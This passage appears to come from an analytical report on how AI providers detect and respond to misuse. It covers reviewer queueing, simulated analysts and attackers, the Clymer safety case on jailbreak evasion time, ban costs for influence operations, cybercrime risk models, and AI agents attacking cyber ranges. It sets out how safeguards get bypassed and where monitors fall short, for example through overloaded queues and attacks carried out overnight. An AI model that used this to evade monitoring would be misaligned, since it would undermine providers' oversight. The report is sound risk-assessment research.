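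The simulated day begins with a queue of alerts that arrived overnight or were left from the day before. Most are harmless, as in real life, where the overwhelming majority are legitimate activity, false alarms or technical faults. The program gives each alert a type and a true threat level, using likelihoods from the real team's records. The threat level is the sum of three scores, for how targeted the attack is, how important the affected machine is, and how dangerous the perpetrator seems.

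Five analysts then choose which alerts to work on. Each sees a random value around an alert's true threat level, and more expert analysts tend to see values closer to it. The alert's novelty and its resemblance to recent serious threats also influence the perceived level. An analyst goes down the list until an alert looks serious enough, and lowers her standard if none does.

An investigation can involve any of 13 tasks, such as retrieving an email, analysing a computer's memory or blocking part of the network. How long a task takes and how much evidence it produces depend on the analyst's skill with the task and its software. Analysts can hand a task to a more skilled colleague, but it waits if that colleague is busy. The analyst closes the case once the evidence reaches her threshold, which depends on how serious she thinks the alert is, so she can close a case wrongly.

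To check the program, the researchers gave all five analysts average skills and simulated 136 alerts with the same threat scores as 136 real ones from the team's records. The simulated and real times to resolve an alert had a correlation of 0.185. This is statistically significant, but the simulation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in real times. Because a correlation ignores scale, it would have been the same even if every simulated time had been ten times too short. The test was also not fully independent, because the likelihoods in the program and the cases for comparison came from the same team's records.

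According to the researchers, the match is weak partly because real analysts put an alert aside and return to it later, while the simulated ones work on it until they finish. They believe that letting the simulated analysts do the same would have improved the correlation, but they did not test this.

In the real records, alerts with higher threat scores took longer to resolve, particularly when an important machine was affected. An average over all alerts, most of them harmless, may therefore understate how long serious cases take. However, resolving a case can take longer than containing it, because an analyst can block an attacker early and then spend days investigating what the attacker did.

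### Why a busy team becomes a slow one

Sandia's program includes a queue, but the study did not measure how delays grow with the workload. A standard formula from queueing theory can be used to calculate this for an invented team of the same size. Suppose alerts arrive at random and five analysts, working around the clock, deal with them in order of arrival. Each alert takes one analyst half an hour on average, with random variation, so the team can handle ten an hour.

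| Alerts per hour | Share of the analysts' time in use | Average wait before someone opens an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 46 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 hours 45 minutes |

Raising the number of alerts by 10%, from nine an hour to 9.9, makes the average wait almost 13 times as long, because a team needs spare capacity to recover from a busy spell. Suppose the analysts can handle ten alerts an hour and a bad morning leaves ten extra in the queue. If eight alerts arrive an hour, the backlog shrinks by two an hour and is gone in about five hours. At 9.9 an hour, it shrinks by only one alert every ten hours, so clearing it takes about 100 hours, and another busy spell will probably come first. At more than ten an hour, the queue grows indefinitely.

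Response time depends on the false-positive rate. If a provider lowered a monitor's threshold, the extra false alarms could raise its reviewers' workload from 90% to 99% of capacity. The monitor would detect misuse slightly earlier, but each case would wait nine hours longer for a reviewer. In the freight company example, only five hours remained after detection, so nobody would have opened the case in time.

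Analysts in the Sandia simulation, like sensible analysts in practice, take the most threatening alerts first rather than working in order of arrival. They therefore reach misuse that looks serious sooner, but they reach misuse that looks routine last, which is a particular problem with insiders.

A provider of AI services can't solve this by hiring more reviewers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one by hand for half an hour would take nearly 4,000 people working eight hours a day, not counting time spent on accounts that turned out to be innocent. Automated systems must therefore do most of the reviewing, and human review matters mainly for difficult cases.

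### A model of an analyst's judgement

Sandia's simulated analysts misjudge alerts by a random amount. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2012), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, derived the mistakes from a theory of memory instead. According to instance-based learning theory, people judge a new event by recalling a similar one. The simulated analyst watches 25 events on a company's network, eight of which come from an attacker. For each event, the analyst knows which machine and directory it concerned, whether the alarm system reacted, and whether the operation succeeded. The program then finds the stored experience with the highest activation:

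activation = B + S + ε

B is higher for experiences the analyst has recalled often or recently, S is higher for experiences that more closely resemble the new event, and ε is random noise. If the recalled experience is a threat, the analyst adds one to a running count. When the count reaches a fixed tolerance, the analyst declares an attack and the run ends.

Dutt and colleagues gave half of their simulated analysts a memory in which 90% of experiences were threats, and the other half one with 10%. The tolerance was either one or seven. The attacker's eight events came either at the beginning of the sequence (an "impatient" attack) or at the end (a "patient" one). They ran each of the eight combinations 500 times instead of the planned 1,500, having found that the results were almost the same.

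They measured accuracy with d′, which compares how often an analyst recognises threats with how often he mistakes harmless events for threats. Zero means he can't tell them apart. When the threats came early, analysts with many threats in memory scored 2.71 with a tolerance of one and 2.26 with a tolerance of seven. Those with few threats in memory scored 0.33 and −0.06. When the threats came late, analysts with many threats in memory scored −2.63 with both tolerances, which is far worse than chance.

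When the threats came late, analysts with many threats in memory declared an attack after only 10% of the attacker's events on average, compared with 53% when the threats came early. This was mostly because they had already raised the alarm during the 17 harmless events at the start, before the attacker had done anything. A provider could similarly overstate how quickly it detects misuse if it counted every early flag on an account that later misused the system as an early detection.

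The share of attacks detected has a similar flaw. It was 97% for analysts with many threats in memory and 17% for the others. Dutt and colleagues counted a success whenever the analyst declared an attack before the last event, and every sequence contained an attack, so an analyst who always declared an attack at the first event would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also need sequences without an attack.

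The hit rates and timings reported by Dutt and colleagues come from a computer simulation in which no real analysts took part. They assumed the contents of memory and the tolerance, and took the rates of forgetting and noise from the default settings of another cognitive model. They say that the predictions need validating against human data. A press release about the study, *Improving cyber attack detection through computer modeling* (2012), opens by claiming that it shows real analysts are not prepared for drawn-out attacks, although the late attacks in the simulation were no longer than the early ones.

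### An attacker who weighs the risk

The attacker in Dutt and colleagues' model follows a script whatever the defender does, but in the ADVISE method (Adversary View Security Evaluation) the simulated attacker chooses each step. The modeller draws a graph of the possible attack steps, assigns each step a cost and a chance of detection, and assigns each goal a payoff. Before every step, the attacker weighs these according to his priorities, and he can choose to do nothing.

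A similar but simpler calculation shows how much this can change. Suppose stolen records are worth $10,000 to a thief, but nothing if the provider stops him in time. He can steal them fast for $500, with a 40% chance of being stopped, or slowly for $5,000, with a 10% chance. If he is stopped, an outsider also loses accounts worth $1,000, while an insider loses a job he values at $30,000.

| Thief | Expected gain from the fast theft | Expected gain from the slow theft | Choice |
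|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | $5,100 | $3,900 | Fast |
| Insider | −$6,500 | $1,000 | Slow |

Now the provider improves its monitoring and stops 60% of fast thefts. A simulation with a scripted outsider would predict that the share of thefts stopped rises from 40% to 60%. An outsider who weighs his options would switch to the slow theft, because the fast one is now worth only $2,900, and the share would fall to 10%. The improvement has still made theft less profitable, so fewer people may attempt it, even though the share of thefts stopped, taken alone, makes it look like a failure.

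The insider responds differently. If the provider raises its chance of stopping slow thefts from 10% to 15%, his expected gain becomes an expected loss of $1,000, so he attempts no theft. Records of detection times would not include this success because there was no attack to detect.

Attackers may also give up before they succeed. *Cybersecurity Strategies* describes a calculation for an attacker who tries to defeat a protection scheme by trial and error. His best decision is to stop if he has not succeeded after about 151 hours, because his chances improve too little after that. If he follows this rule, he succeeds about one time in four. A simulation that lets every attacker continue until he succeeds or the defender stops him would overestimate the danger from such attackers.

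ADVISE computes the attacker's choices and how often they succeed, but the modeller has to assume the attacker's priorities, the cost of each step and the chances of detection. The attacker also can't take a route missing from the graph. Lange and colleagues recommend that governments minimise investment in methods that rely on attack graphs. They favour simulating attacks as individual events that would appear in a system's records, and they call for validated models of how attackers and defenders think.

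### Adapting the simulations to an AI service

None of these simulations describes misuse of an AI service, and adapting them would take more than renaming their parts. One difficulty is that the analyst in Dutt and colleagues' model watches 25 events, while a coding agent might send 2,000 requests in a day. If the analyst mistakes 1% of harmless requests for threats and never resets the count, an innocent customer reaches a tolerance of seven threats after about 700 requests. The model would have to count threats within a period or as a share of activity.

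The interval between checks matters just as much. A monitor with a 1% chance of detecting an intruder at each check detects 38% of two-day intrusions if it checks every hour, and practically all if it checks every minute. These figures assume that checks are independent, but in practice a classifier that misses a request at 10:00 will probably miss a similar one at 10:01. The same caveat applies to CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), in which intrusions end very quickly unless attackers are several orders of magnitude better at hiding than defenders are at finding them at each test.

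Sandia's program would need night shifts to account for the speed of attackers. An agent that needs eleven hours could start at 18:00 and finish at 05:00, before the analysts arrived and saw the alerts it had triggered. The program would also need automated measures that act within seconds. Cohen's study would need to add a threat profile for a novice who works at an expert's pace because an AI system does the work.

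An agent would also change the prices of the steps in ADVISE. The slow theft costs $5,000 largely because it takes a person many hours. If an agent reduced that to $500, the outsider's expected gain from the theft would rise to $8,400, and he would choose it from the start. Cheaper labour may therefore lead attackers to choose slower attacks, as well as letting them work faster.

When a service has many accounts, the program has to simulate all of them at once, including those of harmless customers, who generate most of the analysts' work. Suppose ten million accounts use a service each day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. Analysts would face 1,000 false alarms a day, but five of them working around the clock at half an hour per alert can handle only 240. Alerts about real misuse wait in the same queue as the false alarms, so a surge in one kind of misuse delays the response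 to every other kind. A modeller who simulates one attacker at a time and draws each response time independently will miss these delays.

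## Risk models built for AI misuse

A provider about to release a new AI system wants to know how much harm people will do with it. Cohen's and Sandia's simulations don't address this because they model how attacks unfold on a network, not what an AI system adds to them. Since 2023, researchers have built several risk models that do. The one by Clymer and colleagues, which includes the simulation of a broken safeguard described earlier, deals most directly with a provider's own safeguards.

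A risk model for AI misuse forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Shah and colleagues, who take this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, in which they argue that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

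Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case in which a hypothetical developer claims that an assistant with its safeguards in place adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several ways to connect safeguard tests with decisions about releasing a model. The institute is a British government body, and some of its researchers worked on the Clymer paper.

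The misuser in this safety case is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Parts of the argument mention developing pathogens, which explains its long timescale.

### How effort becomes risk

The model assumes that safeguards prevent harm by wasting a misuser's time. Experts first estimate how many attempts people make each year (a), how much damage a successful one does on average (D), and how long people keep trying before they stop, as a probability distribution f(t). They also draw two curves for the chance of success after working for a time t. The curve p₀(t) is for someone with no AI assistant, and p₁(t) is for someone using the assistant without any safeguards. For p₁ the experts can draw on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The yearly risk is then:

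risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Each person's chance depends on how long they last, so someone who stops after a month is counted with the chance of succeeding within one month, and someone who lasts six months with the chance of succeeding within six.

A third curve, p₂(t), describes the assistant with its safeguards switched on. To find it, the developer hires a red team to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, which experts choose to represent a real attempt. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unrestricted assistant would give) and records how long each tester spent evading the safeguards. The result is E(r), the time it takes to get r requests answered, which varies from person to person.

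If a novice can use Q answers a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests in both cases and so reaches the same chance of success, only later:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes three requests a day takes 30 days to make 90 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance after 60 days with the safeguards as after 30 days without them.

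The table applies this to an invented case in which 100 people a year make an attempt and the safeguards double the time everything takes.

| Time before the person stops | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | With unrestricted AI | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 months | 10 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

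Clymer and colleagues define the assistant's uplift as the risk it adds, which is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without AI. Here the uplift is 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1 successful attempts a year, multiplied by the damage each one does. Without safeguards, the 1.1 would be 5.8.

The May 2025 version of the paper has what must be a misprint in its formula for the risk without AI. The formula uses p₁, the curve for the unrestricted assistant, but it should use p₀ according to the definitions just above it. Using the formula as printed gives an uplift of 1.9 − 6.6, or −4.7, and would imply that any assistant whose safeguards slow misusers down makes the world safer.

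Even the corrected formula can give a negative uplift. If safeguards made everything take six times as long, a six-month attempt would have the same 1% chance of success as one month of unrestricted work. The same person would have a 5% chance without AI, so a sensible misuser would stop using the assistant. A modeller can account for this by using the higher of p₀ and p₂.

The risk also depends on how much misusers differ from each other. Suppose half of them get past the safeguards at once, while the other half need three times as long as they would without safeguards. On average, the safeguards still double the time needed. But if two months of unrestricted work give a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 3.7 a year, instead of the 1.9 expected if the safeguards doubled every misuser's time, because they don't slow half the misusers at all. Clymer and colleagues account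 for such differences by keeping E(r) as a distribution. A developer who replaced it with its average would underestimate the risk.

### Bans as lost time

The model represents bans as an increase in E(r). During the main test, the developer tells the red team when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban, but leaves their accounts open so that they can spend more time looking for weaknesses. A separate red team measures the penalty by timing how long it takes to regain access despite identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't try. If getting a new account takes a week and a novice triggers four bans, E(r) increases by four weeks.

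The model therefore has no detection time in the sense of the earlier sections. In the model, a ban delays a misuser but never ends the attempt, and it makes no difference whether the ban comes on the first day or the day before he succeeds. That may be reasonable for an outsider who can come back under another name. It is wrong for an insider, whose employer can withdraw all access permanently, and for anyone the police arrest after the developer reports them. Clymer and colleagues include such reports among the safeguards, but the equations leave out their effect, which makes the estimate more cautious.

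A modeller could add permanent bans by making E(r) infinite for some misusers from a certain request onwards. The developer would then need to know how far misusers usually get before it stops them, which is the same information Sandia's analysts needed about intruders in a building.

### When one jailbreak defeats every safeguard

The model includes response time when a safeguard fails for everyone. The red team in the safety case keeps working after release and tracks what misusers find and share. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

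Clymer and colleagues use their simulation to check whether a month is short enough. Each attempt starts on a random date and at first progresses along the slow curve, p₂. When a universal jailbreak appears, the program moves each attempt to the point on the fast curve, p₁, that has the same chance of success as the attempt's current one, and the attempt continues from there. For example, if safeguards double the time an attempt takes, a novice who has worked for two months when the jailbreak appears has made one month of unrestricted progress, and continues at the unrestricted rate.

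For each day, the program then multiplies an attempt's chance of success by the probability that the person stops on that day, adds up the results for all attempts, and converts the total into a yearly rate of damage. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of random variation in when people start.

The printed pseudo-code seems to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. For example, an attempt's 10% chance of success would jump to 20% as soon as the jailbreak appeared. This error is conservative because it overstates the risk, and the program that produced the published graph may not contain it.

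Applying the procedure to the invented case, without the double counting, shows why the risk climbs gradually. For the figures, the chance of success is assumed to rise in a straight line between the values already given.

| Time since the jailbreak appeared | Successful attempts, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.9 |
| 1 month | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 6.6 |

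Someone who was about to give up when the jailbreak appeared hardly benefits from it. After six months, everyone still trying has had unrestricted help since they began, and the rate settles at what it would be for an assistant without safeguards.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month seems to have plenty of time. Both numbers are only illustrative, since the three months come from example settings and the one month is arbitrary. In the invented case, a threshold of five successful attempts a year would leave the developer almost two and a half months, but a threshold of three would leave only about three weeks.

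The two periods may also start at different moments. The three months start when the jailbreak appears. In the safety case, the developer promises to act within a month of identifying the rising risk, although according to a footnote the month also includes the time taken to notice the problem. If the month covers only the response, a developer who uses all of it has two months to discover the jailbreak. The paper relies on continuous testing to make discovery quick, but the simulation doesn't include a distribution of discovery times.

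It also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems doubtful for a jailbreak that spreads on public forums. If the number of new attempts doubled on the day the jailbreak appeared, the rate after three months in the invented case would be 9.2 a year instead of 5.6.

### Why fast harms don't fit

The risk in the table takes six months to reach its new level because the longest attempts take six months. If every attempt took two days, the risk would reach that level in two days, and a response that took a month would come too late to stop the attempts made in the meantime. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues leave harms from such quick attempts as an open question.

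The theft from the freight company, which would have taken eleven hours, doesn't count as an attempt under their definition. Most of the model's five other assumptions are also easier to defend for a novice working alone than for a person with a coding agent.

| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| An attempt takes at least two weeks | An agent copies a company's records in a day |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | A more capable assistant attracts more people |
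| Attempts are independent | One misuser passes a working method on to others |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes a successful attack more damaging |
| Misusers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They find some of the answers elsewhere |
| Misusers can't benefit from more than a fixed number of requests a day | An agent makes thousands and uses the results at once |

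Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can always make them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This works for the daily limit, which the developer can set higher. It is harder to see how this would work for the two-week minimum, since the calculation leaves out any theft that takes a day.

The daily limit also affects the value of quick repairs. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak gets only a few useful answers before the next daily update, which may close it. A tester could use the same jailbreak to get the whole set of requests answered in one sitting, so the developer keeps the test realistic by also running the update whenever a tester has had three requests answered. An agent would behave like the tester and would often finish before the daily update.

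The method also has trouble with computer crime, which takes so many forms that no set of requests can easily represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or close to innocent uses, reasoning that misusers who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

### What a ban costs a propagandist

Two years earlier, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) also treated bans as a cost to the misuser. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, asked whether a provider could make its language model too expensive for people who run influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion, often through fake social media accounts.

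From job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, he estimated that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of 44 cents a post. He assumes that writers who instead review a language model's drafts work two to ten times as fast, though they have to discard some drafts. If 75% of the drafts are usable, using the model would save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts.

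Monitoring eats into these savings. In the model, every draft has the same chance λ of leading to a ban, and every ban costs between half an hour and two hours of work before the operation can resume. The number of bans follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a constant average rate. On average:

cost of bans = c × λ × n/u

Here c is the cost of one ban, $6.84 on average, n is the number of posts the propagandist needs, and u is the share of drafts that are usable. If 75% of drafts are usable, ten million posts require 13.3 million drafts. If one draft in 1,000 leads to a ban, the bans cost about $91,000 in total, which is too little to deter anyone. At one in 100, they cost $912,000. Musser estimates that a provider would have to detect about 4% of drafts (95% interval: 0.9% to 12%) to make the propagandist go back to human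 writers.

A detection rate per draft can be converted into a detection time if the pace of work is known. At the middle values of Musser's ranges, one worker processes 90 drafts an hour, so at a detection rate of one in 1,000 drafts, the provider detects the account after about 11 hours of work. If ten workers share the account, the provider detects it after little more than an hour. In both cases, the operation already has about 750 usable posts. The model measures only the operation's costs, so it leaves out the posts' effect on readers.

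Bans matter even less if the propagandist can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run without monitoring. Suppose that both models produce usable drafts more than half the time, and that the open one is 90% as reliable as the monitored one. A detection rate of about 0.2% is then enough to make the propagandist switch, and the monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. The provider would record that the misuse had stopped, even though the propaganda continued.

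### Nine models of cybercrime

Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, but AI may also tempt more people to become attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include this effect. Their project, led by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, covers nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a state. For each one, they estimate:

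yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. Small improvements at each step then have a large combined effect. A ten-step attack with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds 35% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 95%, the attack succeeds 60% of the time.

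The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect others. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. Here, the arrows start from an AI system's results on two collections of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Once the modeller enters the hardest task the system can solve, the network gives distributions for the number of attackers, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do.

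No data connect a test result with the number of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues had to ask experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. Even for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to provide about 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

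The team converted these answers into distributions. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the distribution's mean was (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, if an expert is certain that there are between 10 and 100 gangs and thinks 20 is most likely, the mean is 32. In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the program chooses one expert and draws every number from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the results show how much the experts disagree.

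Asking people about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for eight of them the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both the experts and the language model provided estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, these differences compound, and the experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the language model's. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore a weak reason to trust the language model's totals for the other scenarios.

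According to these models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Systems that could solve every task in the two collections would increase it further. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every scenario.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The language model estimated that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI, which removed some of the rare but very costly outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the shape of the estimates and is not evidence that AI makes espionage less damaging.

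### Where detection went in the cybercrime models

The main description of these networks includes no variable for detection time or response time. Detection affects the results through the chance that a step succeeds. Evading the victim's defences can be a separate step, but Murray and colleagues sometimes include it in the other steps to avoid counting it twice. They cite several articles on dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection, so dwell times may have influenced some of the probabilities. Their summary lists speed among the things AI improves, but the results they report measure the number of attacks a year.

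Without separate times for attack and detection, the experts have to work out in their heads whether the attacker or the defender would finish first. Suppose that copying a company's data takes 12 hours on average, detection also takes 12, and both times are memoryless. If the company responds instantly on detection, the attacker finishes first half the time. If AI halves the copying time, that chance rises to 67%, but if the defender also halves the detection time, it returns to 50%. An expert who answers "50%" may therefore believe that AI speeds up neither side or that it speeds up both. For a company that hadn't improved its monitoring, the attacker's chance would be 50% under the first belief and 67% under the second.

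Murray and colleagues leave out any new defences that companies adopt in response, because they expect attackers to take up AI faster. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, reasoning that people can still get past the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker obtains such access. This would account for a provider's safeguards but not for how quickly it stops misuse, because an attacker who loses access after an hour would count the same as one who keeps it for a month.

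### Uncertain numbers or none

Most of the inputs to these models are judgements. Clymer and colleagues' model has seven inputs, and only E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards, comes mainly from direct measurement. Experts estimate the other six, in some cases with the help of capability tests.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should use studies with human participants to measure how much a frontier model increases people's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. Such studies could replace some of the guesswork about the gap between p₀ and p₁. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled studies would be ideal, but note that they are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic study with state spies. Such studies also measure only existing AI systems, whereas a developer would like to know the risk from the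 next one.

Clymer and colleagues defend their model by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer has to decide whether to release its assistant either way, and without a model it makes the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and that nuclear power and aviation also moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. Their own study gives some support to this. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value, and nobody would have noticed the error in a verbal assessment.

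A sceptic can reply that numbers make guesses look more reliable than they are. If each of the four factors in the cybercrime formula is 50% too high, the estimate of yearly damage is about five times too high, and readers can't tell this from the final figure. They also tend to remember the figure and forget the warnings. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but consider them useful for comparisons and setting priorities.

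That distinction makes the sceptic's objection stronger against the safety case than against the cybercrime models. In the invented example, safeguards that double the time prevent 71% of the successes that an unrestricted assistant would allow, whether 100 or 10,000 people make an attempt each year. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of the comparison. But the hypothetical developer has to show that the risk is below a fixed threshold, which requires both numbers.

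Choosing cautious values doesn't fully solve this. A developer who doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success ends up with a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave open how to make such estimates reliable without this much caution.

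## Controlled tests of attackers and monitors

Experiments can replace some of the experts' estimates in the risk models. Researchers get evidence about attack times by letting people or AI agents attack a system and recording how far they get. They also run monitors on transcripts of known attacks to see how many the monitors flag and when.

### Students against a working network

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, asked computing students to break into a network of 22 workstations and a shared file server that other people were using for ordinary work. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers, all in their final year and keenly interested in computers, and they planted no flaws in the system. As far as they knew, nobody had tried such an experiment before.

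Every student had an ordinary account and physical access to the workstations, so the experiment resembles misuse by an insider more than an attack from outside. The system had hardly any defence. The administrator acted when something broke or a user complained, occasionally searched the file server for error messages, and did not normally look at the workstations.

Olovsson and colleagues argue that effort is a better measure of security than time, because we learn nothing about a system's resistance from the hours when nobody is attacking it. Effort includes the attacker's skill and money as well as the hours worked. Effort is a sensible measure for comparing two systems, but when an attacker has to finish before a monitor stops them, their hours off count too. An AI agent works through the night, so its working time is nearly the same as the elapsed time.

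*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the learning phase, and a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any success there mostly to luck. Attackers succeed far more often in the standard attack phase. In the innovative phase their chances are small again, presumably because they have used up the familiar methods and must invent new ones.

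During the standard phase, the times between successful breaches appeared to be exponentially distributed. The simplest formula for defence success assumes this memoryless distribution, so the result gives the formula modest experimental support. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, which describes two such experiments, says only that an exponential distribution is "not improbable" for this phase, and other distributions might fit the data just as well.

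The finding also covers single breaches by attackers who already know the system. A theft that needs four breaches in a row would resemble the four-stage attack more than the memoryless one. A learning phase also changes the defence's success rate. Suppose an attack averaging 48 hours starts with 24 hours of learning, when the attacker never succeeds, followed by a memoryless phase averaging 24 hours. If detection takes 12 hours on average and the response takes 12, the defence succeeds in 88% of cases, compared with 62% if the whole attack were memoryless. But if the attacker learns by reading manuals at home, the monitor has nothing to detect until the second phase starts, and the success rate is only 40%.

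### Hours spent attacking safeguards

AI developers pay experts to attack their safeguards and sometimes publish how many hours the experts spent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending against universal jailbreaks, has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its subtitle. To estimate how long it takes to defeat a safeguard, a modeller needs to know not only the total hours but also how many testers succeeded and how the hours were divided among all the testers.

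Suppose 100 testers spend 30 hours each and find two universal jailbreaks. If a tester's chance of success were the same in every hour, this would mean one jailbreak per 1,500 hours on average, however the hours were divided among testers. But if every tester needs 20 hours to learn the system before they can succeed, only 1,000 of the 3,000 hours were productive, and the rate is one per 500 productive hours. A single persistent attacker would need about 520 hours on average, including the time spent learning. Dividing total hours by successes therefore makes the safeguard look almost three times as strong against this attacker as it is.

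The hours also cover only evading the safeguards, which is E(r) in Clymer and colleagues' model, not carrying out the attack afterwards. But someone who copies a published jailbreak spends almost no time on evasion. Automated attackers, such as the system Anthropic ran against its own classifiers, make the human figures even less useful.

### AI agents on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lets AI agents attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and an agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language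 model reads and writes.

AISI reports that in tests published in May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported two of ten for GPT-5.5, but chance could easily explain the difference.

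Later models do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulated attack in a chart of AISI results from The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The best open models, which no provider can monitor, trail by about seven months on these cyber ranges.

AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and that agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. It concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained access to the network.

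The results therefore estimate how often an attack succeeds when nobody interferes, as do Cohen's simulations without defences. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds in 60% of them has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A defence that stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would lower the chance per attempt to 30% and the chance over three attempts to 66%.

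AISI plots the number of steps the agents completed against the number of tokens they used, and the results do not include an attack time for the agents. The 20 hours is an estimate for a human, so a modeller who used it as the agents' attack time would probably give the defender far too much time.

They also do not show how noisy the agents were. An agent that set off an alarm at the second step would get the same result as one that set off none, although a real company might stop the first within minutes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it scores evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the evaluation found a sharp increase in overall cyber capability. Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The evasion scores suggest that better attackers are not necessarily harder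 to detect, but one company's tests of two models are thin evidence.

The RAND Corporation study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that useful tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It acknowledges that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence on skill is a problem for modellers because a result against one team may not apply to another. But an experiment without defenders cannot measure defence success.

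### A monitor that links accounts

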